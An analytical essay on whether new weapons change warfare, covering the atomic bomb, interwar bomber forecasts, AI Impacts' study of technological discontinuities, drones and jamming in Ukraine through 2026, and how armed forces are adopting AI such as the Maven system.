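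Some of Brodie's other forecasts were poor. He thought rockets with a range of thousands of miles were still very far off, but the Soviet Union successfully tested one in August 1957. He doubted that navies would have much to do in an atomic war, but submarines carrying nuclear missiles became the hardest second-strike forces to destroy. He also found it hard to see how fear of the bomb could keep both sides from using it without also preventing the war, but India and Pakistan, both with nuclear weapons, fought a limited war in Kashmir in 1999. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) acknowledges some wrong predictions but judges that "nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future". His errors were mostly about equipment and dates, and he was right about how retaliation would change the purpose of armed forces.

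### Where the break came, and Mueller's doubts

Nuclear weapons changed the four levels of war very unevenly. At the level of tools, they were an obvious discontinuity. Battles changed least, because nobody has fought one with nuclear weapons on both sides. Brodie expected that even an unused bomb would make it too risky to gather large forces in one place, but the United States massed two army corps in the Saudi desert in 1991, though its enemy did not have the bomb.

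Nuclear weapons have not done much to decide who wins wars either. The United States accepted an armistice in Korea and lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union gave up in Afghanistan. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falklands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than threats by other states.

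The strongest claim for a break is that nuclear weapons changed whether states fight at all. The great powers have not fought a general war against one another since 1945. Before the bomb, Europe's longest periods without a war between great powers lasted about forty years, after 1815 and after 1871. The current one has lasted more than eighty years, or more than seventy if the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea counts as a great-power war.

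The political scientist John Mueller thinks the bomb deserves little of the credit for the absence of another world war since 1945. In his 1988 article "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons", he argued that the leaders of 1945 had enough other reasons to avoid one, having just been through a world war. The Soviet Union had also gained a great deal, expected history to favour communism, and had seen how much American factories could produce. Mueller granted that nuclear war was more frightening than conventional war, but compared the difference to that between jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one, since almost nobody who enjoys life would do either.

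This comparison is weak because governments had already jumped from the fifth floor twice, by fighting two world wars. Brodie wrote in 1946 that revulsion against war was probably deeper in the 1930s than in any earlier period, yet war came because dictators and their generals believed that aggression would succeed without heavy losses. Germany's quick victory over France in 1940 showed that such a hope was sometimes realistic. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, replied to Mueller in the same journal that nuclear weapons had removed that hope. In a conventional war, the winner can protect its own people by defeating the enemy's army, but in a nuclear war both countries can lose everything, whichever is winning.

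Mueller can reply that Hitler was unusual, and that no comparable leader came to power in a major country after 1945. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb, and wars between great powers were so rare before 1945 that eighty years without one suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bomb kept the peace. Jervis has the stronger argument, because memories of a war fade in a generation or two, and the peace has outlasted most of the people who remember the last one. But even if Mueller is right, nuclear weapons were a real break from earlier weapons, and they changed what the nuclear powers built and planned for.

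### The bombers that would win in days

Between the wars, many people made claims about the ordinary bomber much like Brodie's about the atomic bomb. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in 1921 that air attacks on cities would break a nation's will before its army could do much. Stanley Baldwin, then a leading member of the British government, told Parliament in 1932 that the bomber would always get through. British officials planned for a war that Germany would try to end quickly by attacking London.

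Most of their casualty estimates came from a 1924 Air Staff assumption, based on the German raids of 1917–18, that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, describes how officials multiplied this figure by the tonnage the Air Staff thought Germany could drop. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure came from. That year a committee assumed that a sixty-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. In March 1938 news reports from the Spanish Civil War put the toll from 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona at 3,000, and the department planning air-raid precautions raised the figure to 72 casualties a ton. Airminded's *Repost* cites official estimates of 3,500 tons on London in the first day, 700 tons a day after that, and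 24 dead for each ton. Over sixty days these would imply more than a million deaths.

Officials expected panic as well. Eminent psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. The police asked for 17,000 regular soldiers to control the crowds leaving London. In April 1939 the ministry sent local authorities a million burial forms.

Germany began its heavy bombing of London a year after the war started. The wartime results are from *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter by Titmuss.

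| | Pre-war estimate | Wartime result |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

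The estimate of 1.8 million casualties, at fifty per ton, implies about 36,000 tons of bombs in sixty days. In large cities each ton actually killed four or five people, so that tonnage would have killed roughly 150,000 to 180,000. The wrong casualty rate therefore made the estimate of deaths more than three times too high. The rest of the error came from overestimating how fast the German air force could drop bombs. It dropped about 71,000 tons on the whole country in more than five years.

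Titmuss credits some of the gap to shelters and other precautions, which reduced exposure as dispersal does on a battlefield. Moving people even a few miles from the centre of London made them much safer. He thought precautions could not explain the whole gap, and also blamed uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research on what high explosive does, and too much respect for the power of dictatorships. But the planners underestimated the damage to houses per ton of bombs. For every civilian killed, the bombs drove 35 people out of their homes, and the government had prepared far more carefully for mass burials than for homelessness.

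Baldwin was mostly right about bombers, since enough of them usually got through, but the forecasters were wrong about what the bombing would do. British and American bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people in Germany, yet German factories built about 19,000 tanks in 1944, up from about 12,000 in 1943. The atomic bomb, first used in 1945, had the destructive power that Douhet had wrongly attributed to conventional bombs.

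### Jumps on a graph and jumps in war

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched the history of all kinds of technology for abrupt jumps (*Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace, 2020). For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and fitted a straight line or exponential curve to past records. When a new record was above the trend, they calculated how many years the trend would have needed to reach it. They counted the jump as a large, robust discontinuity if the trend would have needed more than a hundred years and was clear enough for the jump to stand out. A large improvement might therefore not count if the earlier trend was already steep.

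They examined 37 trends, or 38 by the count in Grace's summary, and found ten such events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC;
- the steamship Great Eastern, 1858;
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866;
- the Paris Gun, 1918;
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919;
- the George Washington Bridge, 1931;
- the first nuclear weapons, 1945;
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which the list dates to 1958;
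- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones, 1987.

Three of the ten were weapons. Alcock and Brown made the 1919 flight in a modified bomber, so it also counted as a jump in how fast a military load could cross the Atlantic. For nuclear weapons, the researchers measured how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of explosive. This figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then to about 4,500 with the Nagasaki bomb.

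About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump, but Grace warns against using that as a base rate for technology in general. The researchers chose many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so a third is at best an upper limit. Large jumps also made up only about one in seventy new records. Grace says many details might change with more work, though she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three events.

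The Paris Gun shows that such a jump may matter little in war. Germany used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells climbed to about 25 miles. The previous record the researchers had found was roughly one mile. But each shell carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city. It killed about 250 people and did not change the war. Armies do not try to fire shells as high as possible, so a designer who gave up accuracy and explosive power for range could easily break the altitude record. Grace found more discontinuities in such secondary features than in measures of how well a product does its main job.

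Speed across the Atlantic was a more useful measure, but only because the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Germany's wartime V-2 rocket was already almost impossible to intercept, yet Brodie doubted that the economic damage it did equalled what Germany had spent on it. A nuclear warhead made such a rocket worth the money. A weapon can also change war without any jump in the researchers' figures. They found no discontinuity in rate of fire when rifles that load from the rear appeared, because other guns of the time fired about as fast. But such a rifle let a soldier reload lying down, and it helped Prussia defeat Austria in 1866. Even nuclear weapons were no clear jump in explosive power per dollar at first, but they mattered to Brodie because so few had to reach their targets.

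### Telling a real break from a false alarm

Brodie's reasoning suggests some signs of a real break that a forecaster can look for before a war. The table below lists them, along with one that the bomber estimates suggest. The last column applies them to the magazine rifle and the machine gun as they stood at the end of the nineteenth century, a case that was not used to choose the signs.

| Sign of a real break | Atomic bomb, 1946 | Ordinary bombers, late 1930s | Rifles and machine guns, 1899 |
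|---|---|---|---|
| A few hits are enough | Yes, one to ten bombs per city | No, thousands of tons were not enough | No |
| The target cannot hide, spread out or absorb the damage | Yes | No, people could shelter or leave | No, soldiers could dig trenches |
| The war may end before anyone can learn | Yes | No, London had months | No |
| The forecast rests on measured effects | Yes, a test and two cities | No, a handful of raids | Mostly, from firing trials and recent wars |

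The column on bombers relies on hindsight. A British official in 1938 who trusted the figure of 72 casualties per ton of bombs could have answered yes to the first three signs, so he would have needed the last one to avoid the mistake. He could have asked where the number came from and how bombed cities had responded. Madrid had been under air attack since late 1936 and was still holding out. Barcelona did not surrender after the raids of March 1938 and fell to an army ten months later. The government could also have tested bombs on buildings.

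Grace suggests other features that might explain the nuclear jump. Fission was a new physical phenomenon, it was already worth a huge effort by the time people understood its possibilities, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. The new physics would have distinguished the atomic bomb from the bomber, but major scientific discoveries are common and few lead straight to a new capability. Thresholds are more useful for forecasting. Rocket speeds had been rising more quickly than aircraft speeds, and a rocket has to fly very fast to cross an ocean, so an observer who followed both trends could have forecast the jump of 1957.

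Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway builder, foresaw the Western Front better than most of the generals who later commanded there. His six-volume study of future war, published in 1898, forecast what the new rifles and guns would do. Smokeless powder let riflemen fire without giving away their position, and the new rifles killed at a distance that an attacker would need many minutes to cross. Bloch concluded that attacks on prepared positions would fail with terrible losses and that everybody would dig in. The spade, he told the journalist W. T. Stead, would be "as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle". He expected a long deadlock until hunger and bankruptcy decided the war, and he thought revolution might follow.

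He also believed that a great war had become impossible except as suicide, and hoped that governments would see this. In 1914 they went to war anyway, many expecting a short one. Their economies held out much longer than he had thought they would, though Russia collapsed into revolution in 1917 and Germany in 1918. By then armies had learned to attack again, using the methods of the modern system.

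Based on the signs in the table, a forecaster in 1899 should have expected the new guns to upset battles until armies adapted, and not to change war permanently. That is roughly what happened, but adapting took most of the First World War, and about nine million soldiers died in it. The signs can help predict whether adaptation will eventually make a weapon less effective, but not how many people will die first, so a government in 1914 would have been terribly mistaken to take a "no" in the table as reassurance.

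Bloch and Brodie both used a weapon's effects to judge whether states would go to war, and only Bloch's conclusion failed within his readers' lifetimes. Bloch relied on statesmen to understand a prediction about trenches, food and money that would take years to come true, and each of them could hope to win first. Brodie wrote that the horror of the atomic bomb would not prevent war by itself. He wanted a force that could strike back even after the cities were destroyed, so that an attacker could expect punishment within days.

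## Have drones in Ukraine changed war or only its tools?

A small attack drone is an ordinary weapon by the criteria that set the atomic bomb apart. One hit wrecks a vehicle at most, soldiers can hide from it, and the armies in Ukraine have had almost five years to learn how. Many observers nevertheless think drones have transformed the war. Stephen Biddle disagreed in "Back in the Trenches", published in Foreign Affairs in 2023 after eighteen months of full-scale war. Drones have overtaken artillery as the main cause of death in the three years of fighting since, so his argument can now be tested as a forecast.

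### Biddle's comparison with the World Wars

Biddle accepted that many of the tools were new but argued that their results mostly were not. *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), the short version of his essay in Military Times, compares tank losses in Ukraine with those in the world wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with. Britain lost 98 per cent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918. Germany's losses were 113 per cent of the tanks it had at the start of the year in 1943 and 122 per cent in 1944, which was possible only because its factories kept building more. Few people concluded in 1918 or 1943 that the tank was obsolete.

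For artillery, Biddle took the Ukrainian defence ministry's figure for total Russian casualties and assumed that shells caused 85 per cent of them. That gave about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He described this as a steady rise of about 0.05 a year. By his three figures, the rise was slightly faster after 1945 than before, but there was no sudden jump.

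In an October 2023 talk, Council on Foreign Relations' *Academic Webinar* (2023), Biddle compared how much ground different attacks had gained. Russia took about 109,000 square kilometres in the first couple of months, and Ukraine won back about 49,000 around Kyiv and later 6,000 around Kharkiv. Yet Russia needed ten months to take the single city of Bakhmut. Drones were in heavy use throughout, so they could not explain why some attacks worked and others failed. Biddle explained the difference through the modern system. Attackers broke through where the defence was shallow and short of reserves, and failed where it was deep. He explained the failure of Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive in the same way in a follow-up essay, described in SIWPS's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*.

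He expected defences to get deeper, armies to hold back more reserves and hide better, and vehicles with jammers and anti-aircraft guns to join tanks and infantry. He did not expect large attacks to become impossible. He also warned against changing too much. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Air Force designed its aircraft to deliver nuclear weapons, then had to use them in a conventional war in Vietnam.

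### What loss rates leave out

Biddle measured losses, which also depend on how much armies expose themselves. If tank crews stay far behind the front because drones would destroy them, armies lose few tanks and the loss rate looks normal. His tank figures therefore cannot show whether armies could still use tanks as they had in 1943.

Cheap drones have also weakened one part of his argument. He reasoned that dispersal protects soldiers even when the enemy can see them, since nobody can afford to fire a $100,000 guided shell at every two-man foxhole. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* puts the price of a small attack drone at about $500, so an army could buy 200 of them for the price of one such shell. Even if only one in twenty hit anything, each hit would cost $10,000, which makes a single soldier worth attacking.

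Biddle's warning about evidence has held up much better. Drone units post videos of their successes, but not of the flights that crashed or found an empty field. He said these failures were the vast majority of flights. Anyone who judges drones by the footage will overrate them.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

Ukraine's defence ministry attributed about 30,000 Russian casualties a month to Ukrainian drones between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). CSIS estimated Russian losses from all causes at nearly 35,000 a month in 2025, and the Ukrainian General Staff counted 42,020 in August 2026. If the true monthly total was between those two figures, drones caused roughly 70 to 90 per cent of Russian casualties, about the share Biddle attributed to artillery in 2023. The estimate is rough because Ukraine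 has reasons to inflate its counts and the sources may define a casualty differently. But it means that casualties per hundred shells no longer measure how deadly the battlefield is.

Bad weather considerably reduces the number of soldiers drones hit. On 13 November 2026 Russia attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. The number of soldiers Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting fell from 688 the day before to 437, although an attack normally brings more soldiers into the open (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). This figure covers only one day.

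According to CSIS's January 2026 report *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, vehicles have difficulty operating within 15 kilometres of the front, and infantry walk the last 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. Russian commanders send small, often poorly trained squads forward with some support from armoured or light vehicles. The 15-kilometre figure is a general description of the eastern front rather than a measurement, and the depth must vary with terrain, weather and the number of drone crews nearby.

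Production numbers are even vaguer. Nick Carter, a retired general who led Britain's armed forces until 2021, writes of small drones "produced in the millions for Ukraine" in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026), but doesn't give a year or a total.

CSIS has calculated how far the front moved per day in several offensives, including the Somme (*Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine*) and Robotyne (*Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*).

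| Offensive | Period | Metres per day |
|---|---|---|
| Somme (Britain and France) | 1916 | 80 |
| Robotyne (Ukraine) | June to August 2023 | 90 |
| Pokrovsk (Russia) | February 2024 to January 2026 | 70 |
| Kupiansk (Russia) | November 2024 to January 2026 | 23 |
| Chasiv Yar (Russia) | February 2024 to January 2026 | 15 |
| Huliaipole (Russia) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 297 |

The comparison is loose because the two-year average includes long pauses, while the Huliaipole figure covers only two months. It still partly supports Biddle. Russian troops using the same kinds of drone advanced four times as fast at Huliaipole as at Pokrovsk, so something other than drones must explain much of the difference.

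But neither side has repeated the large advances of 2022. Russia seized about 115,000 square kilometres in the first five weeks of its invasion, then 3,604 in all of 2024 and 4,831 in 2025. In 2026 it took about 1,700 by the Ukrainian army chief's count and 6,500 by Russia's, according to *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the front partly from published footage, also recorded a slowdown. Its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026) credited Russia with about 90 square kilometres in August, compared with 505 a year earlier, and Ukraine with regaining at least 130. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that, by ISW's count, Russian troops seized or consolidated 197 square kilometres that month, but Russia's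 net gain was under 20.

Russian casualties per square kilometre taken rose sharply. CSIS's figures for 2025 imply about 80, while ISW calculated 465 for August 2026, using the Ukrainian General Staff's count. Drones were not the only cause. After Russia's record losses in October, Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told the Kyiv Independent that Russian officers had orders to take places by fixed dates and could not call off a failing attack (Rushton, 2026, *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*).

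### Jamming and the fibre-optic cable

Each side has repeatedly found ways to counter the other's drones. When the invasion began, Ukraine's main armed drone was the TB2, a large Turkish aircraft that destroyed many vehicles in exposed Russian columns. Russian commanders stopped exposing their columns, and Russian air defences shot down so many TB2s that Ukraine stopped flying them. Both sides switched to small drones that cost less than an anti-aircraft missile. Defenders then turned to guns, whose bullets are cheaper than any drone, and to jamming, which disrupts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. All this had happened by October 2023, twenty months into the war.

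Jamming also works against weapons that steer by satellite. The United States gave Ukraine HIMARS guided rockets in June 2022, and by August 2023 Russian forces were routinely jamming their GPS signals, making the rockets much less accurate. Ukraine later jammed Russian glide bombs and could push them up to a kilometre off course.

Drone makers responded to jamming with fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin glass thread as they fly. The thread carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, so there is no radio link to jam. By 2025 both sides were flying these drones at ranges of up to 10 kilometres, at most about two years after jamming had become a standard defence. Defenders have to shoot such a drone down, block its path or hide, much as soldiers had to do before jammers existed.

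### Interceptors and jet-powered drones

Russia also bombards Ukrainian cities with long-range drones, and the Ukrainian air force has published enough numbers to trace one round of adaptation. By 2026 Ukraine's defences, which included cheap interceptor drones, were stopping 90 to 95 per cent of slow, propeller-driven drones. In late April Russia began sending more jet-powered drones, which are harder to intercept. It launched five times as many of these in July as in June, and more than 2,800 in August. Ukraine stopped only about 60 per cent of the jet-powered drones.

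Russia launched 6,583 long-range drones in April, when few were jets. If Ukraine stopped 90 to 95 per cent, between 330 and 660 got through. In August Russia launched 4,943, of which about 1,100 jets and 100 to 200 slower drones would have got through. By this estimate, Russia got roughly two to four times as many drones past the defences in August as in April, with a quarter fewer launches.

After seven months, Ukraine had only partly caught up with Russia's jet-powered drones. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian commander-in-chief as saying that the remaining 20 per cent still left his air defences in "a bloody awful situation". At 80 per cent, with August's mix of drones, about 700 would still get through, more than in April. These are one side's figures, and a drone that gets through does not necessarily hit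 anything.

Nick Reynolds, a RUSI researcher quoted by CSIS, puts the battlefield learning cycle at six weeks. That may be right for a new radio frequency or a software change, but new kinds of drones and the countermeasures to them have taken from several months to two years.

### How much of this is AI?

AI guidance is another way to counter jamming. A jammer is strongest close to the vehicle it protects, so a drone often loses contact with its pilot in the last seconds of an attack. Ukraine has built drones whose software takes over at that point. The pilot picks the target, the software locks onto its image, and the drone flies the final stretch without a radio link. As software got better at spotting vehicles, the Russian army moved some of its supplies by donkey and horse. A Russian general said it was better to lose a donkey than two men in a car. CSIS does not date these steps, so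 it is hard to say how long this round of adaptation took.

Units also use AI to automate take-off and landing and to help identify targets, with a person checking. This has sometimes cut the time between finding a target and destroying it to just over 30 seconds.

Most of what drones have done in Ukraine still does not depend on AI. In February 2024, CNAS found that people piloted most drones on both sides and that few drones were networked together. Fibre-optic drones defeated jamming by connecting to a human pilot through a cable. Carter adds that the cheap drones Ukraine buys in the millions are not designed for software updates, unlike the AI-enabled weapons that he thinks have unused potential. Published casualty counts do not separate out hits that relied on AI guidance. The drones' effects so far have come mainly from cheap cameras, motors, batteries and radios, and from large numbers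 of trained pilots.

The war in Ukraine is weak evidence about how much AI will change warfare. If drones turn out to have changed it less than people thought, that will not show that AI agents will also change it little, because agents have done little of the fighting. If drones have changed it a great deal, that is mostly because the hardware is cheap. But a pilot who steers each drone by hand can attack only one target at a time, and software that flew the whole mission would remove that limit.

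### The case that drones are a substitute

Carter thinks that Ukraine uses drones to make up for the artillery and infantry it lacks, and that the result so far is a stalemate. He compares them to the tanks of 1916, which only gave cover to infantry crossing open ground. The Allies took until 1918 to combine tanks with infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft well enough to win. Drones cannot take or hold ground, so he expects them to work alongside tanks rather than replace them. He also doubts that Ukraine's methods would suit NATO armies, which have more of everything else.

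Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, reached a similar conclusion before most of the fighting in Ukraine. They studied Libya, Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, and treated air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which a drone looking for targets can become one. Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues (2023), in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare*, applied this to large drones such as the American Reaper and the TB2, and argued that they don't favour the attacker because they are vulnerable to air defences. The TB2's fate in Ukraine fits that argument well. It applies less easily to small drones, because an army that loses a $500 drone can send another.

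An article in War on the Rocks quotes the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". On this view, knights dominated medieval battlefields because the Roman institutions that had trained good foot soldiers were gone. Drones may likewise look dominant because they face armies that are weak in other ways. CSIS lists many Russian failings, including poor training, low morale, corruption and weak coordination between different kinds of forces, and an army without them might suffer much less from drones.

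The substitution argument does not easily explain why Russia, which had far more artillery than Ukraine and a large air force, also turned to drones. ISW (2025) reported in December that Russian forces were using drones to try to cut off all supplies to the Ukrainian troops around Pokrovsk, a job that armies usually give to aircraft. Drones were a substitute here too, because Ukrainian air defences had made flying too dangerous for Russia's pilots. But if a well-equipped army and a poorly equipped one both end up relying on the same substitute, other armies may do so as well.

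### The case for a lasting change

In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, credits Ukraine with driving a change in doctrine. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones challenge the principle that an army should concentrate its forces, because they let it concentrate firepower without gathering soldiers in one place.

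The four elements of an RMA are mostly in place. Factories have turned the technology into usable weapons. Organisations have changed too. The Australian Army Research Centre describes how Ukraine's armed forces went from no formal drone specialists to a separate branch for unmanned systems, the first in the world. Both sides have also adopted new methods. In 2025 Russia combined drone attacks on supply routes with small groups that slipped between Ukrainian positions. The Ukrainian outlet 112.ua reports ISW's finding that Russia's average daily advance rose to 13.24 square kilometres that year, from 9.87 the year before, though the gain did not last into 2026.

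The best reply to Biddle is that drones may have taken away the method that ended earlier stalemates, which was massing troops. He is right that the Western Front was deadlocked from 1915 to 1917 and that Germany broke through in 1918 with only nine tanks in its first attack. But Germany had gathered a million soldiers for that attack, and an army that cannot bring vehicles within 15 kilometres of the front cannot easily gather nearly as many. If that remains true, the current stalemate may last until somebody finds a way to clear the sky of drones.

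Biddle could answer that armies have always needed time to find the next method. On the Western Front it took more than three years, and the front in Ukraine has been mostly static for about four. The record of 2024 to 2026 does not rule this out.

### A verdict at four levels

The tools have changed a great deal. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can now hit a single soldier or car several kilometres away, which only expensive guided weapons could do in 2022.

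Battles have changed too, at least when neither army can control the air. The RMA debate left open whether an army can still gather tanks, troops and supplies within reach of enemy sensors. In Ukraine neither side can do so safely. Biddle correctly forecast deeper defences and more hiding, but underestimated how much armies would have to give up using vehicles near the front.

The evidence that drones affect who wins is weaker. According to a 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, drones add tactical abilities but fail to influence strategic outcomes. That seems too strong, because many people expected Ukraine to lose, so a stalemate is a strategic outcome. Drones probably helped Ukraine avoid defeat, along with deep defences, Western aid and Russian mistakes. They could also decide the war slowly by adding to Russia's losses. ISW judges that Russia is struggling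 to recruit enough volunteers to replace its losses, and any compulsory call-up would be a political risk for President Putin.

Drones have told us almost nothing about whether states fight at all. Ukraine already had armed drones in February 2022, and Russia invaded anyway.

A few kinds of evidence would change this verdict. If an army broke through a deep, prepared defence with plenty of drones and advanced tens of kilometres within days, Biddle would be right that the change was only another step. If a force with control of the air and good defences against drones still could not bring its vehicles forward, the change would look permanent and Carter's hopes for NATO armies misplaced. Figures for every drone launched, including the failures, would show how deadly drones are. For AI, the most useful figure would be the number of drones one person can direct in combat. If it rose from one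 to dozens, the next few years of this war would be much more informative about AI than the first five have been.

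## How fast are armed forces absorbing AI, and with what results?

Armed forces have adopted AI much faster in headquarters than in drones. Headquarters use programs that sort intelligence and help choose targets, and American and Israeli forces have now used such programs in war. Drones in Ukraine are weak evidence about military AI, because human pilots still steer most of them. Several scholars had predicted that AI would take a long time to change what organisations can do.

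### The electricity comparison

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) makes the fullest case that armed forces will wait a long time for the main benefits of AI. It compares AI with electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, spreads to many uses and brings large gains only after other things change to suit it. Factory owners saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and reorganised production. Industry had practical generators in the 1870s, but American factories did not get the full benefit until the 1920s.

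Armed forces were slow too. Ding and Dafoe date several military uses of electricity from the invention that made each one practical.

| Use of electricity | Enabling invention or discovery | Widespread use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | Radio waves, 1888 | 1914 | 26 years |
| Ships' guns fired together from one trigger, British navy | Induction motor, 1886 | 1914 | 28 years |
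| Radio in the German air force | Radio waves, 1888 | 1938 | 50 years |
| Electrically driven machine guns, US Army | Induction motor, 1886 | 1960s | About 80 years |

These delays vary too much to give a date for widespread military use of AI. Counting from the early 2010s, when the current wave of AI research began, the British navy's pace would put it in the late 2030s and the German air force's pace in the early 2060s. Ding and Dafoe suggest that the wait could last until around the 2050s, though they acknowledge in a footnote that adoption of new technology may be speeding up. The last row stretches their argument, because an army that lacks an electric machine gun isn't slow to adopt it if it has no pressing need for one.

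They make three predictions about AI. Its effects will build up across many uses, such as logistics, communications and intelligence, and these uses will matter more than any AI weapon. The largest effects will come late. Countries with many ordinary AI engineers will benefit more than those with a few brilliant researchers.

For the last prediction, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia. In 1914 Germany destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg, partly because the Russians had little signalling equipment and sent orders that the Germans could read. One of the two Russian armies there had 25 telephones. Yet Russia's submarines were close to Britain's in quality, so Ding and Dafoe argue that the problem was a weak electrical industry rather than general backwardness. They admit that a single case proves little.

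Their history also includes an exception to the long delay. They credit the telegraph with helping Prussia mobilise quickly and defeat France in 1870, before industry had much use for electricity. A single application of a general-purpose technology can therefore help decide a war decades before most of the technology's effects arrive. People at the time were bad at predicting which application would matter. Magazines predicted electric death rays, and Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", though Russian and Japanese forces were using it in war that year.

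### Cheap prediction and normal technology

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue from economics that as machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, the things it depends on become more valuable, namely good data and human judgement about what the prediction is for. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses the example of a program that can forecast rain, while a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella. Amazon and FedEx have profited from AI because they collected the right data and chose carefully what to predict.

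Armies may lack good data because enemies hide and deceive. They may also lack clear goals because commanders disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy, and to make people more important in war.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to describe technologies that institutions absorb gradually, including ones as important as electricity and the internet. In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products based on it, their adoption by the first users, and the later adaptation of whole organisations. A model's high test score belongs to the first stage and does not show that anyone has a useful product.

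But Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for armed forces. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Army's academy at West Point, tries to explain why in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). He points out that hospitals adopt AI cautiously because patients can sue, and firms do so because they are spending their own money. Taxpayers pay for the armed forces' failed projects, and civilians on the battlefield are harmed by some of their mistakes, while secrecy hides how well their systems work. Armed forces also gain an advantage over rivals by moving first. In its AI Acceleration Strategy, the Pentagon describes a race in which "speed wins", and it threatens to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

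Sullivan makes a good case that armed forces can install AI quickly. This is compatible with Ding and Dafoe's argument, which is about when AI makes an army much more effective. Lawsuits and lost customers slow a firm down, but the firm also learns from them what went wrong. An army without that feedback may adopt AI quickly but take a long time to learn how to use it.

### Daniels's forecast, four years on

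In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”* (Daniels, 2022) forecast that AI would augment reconnaissance-strike over the next decade or so without overturning the way armed forces fight. This forecast can already be checked against actual adoption. Daniels based it on the four elements of a revolution in military affairs, and each has since changed by a different amount.

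Technological change has gone furthest. In 2022 Daniels described AI as advancing quickly but unevenly, and as brittle outside the conditions it was trained for. He also rightly warned analysts not to dismiss applications that looked irrelevant to war. Language models are now one of the six basic capabilities that CSIS lists for the Maven Smart System. According to Sullivan, the Pentagon has given the most advanced commercial AI tools to millions of its people.

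Military systems have also changed a great deal. In the early 2000s, American analysts kept the names of al-Qaeda members in Excel tables. According to Lawfare, an officer named Cukor helped bring Palantir's data software to Afghanistan in 2011, where it showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Cukor later conceived Project Maven to process drone video with AI. The Army awarded a five-year, $480 million contract for Maven in 2024, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced access to Maven for every Marine.

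In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. He wanted this done by the end of the fiscal year in September (DefenseScoop, 2026). Planners also asked for more than $1.5 billion for the following year to widen access, DefenseScoop reported in August. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

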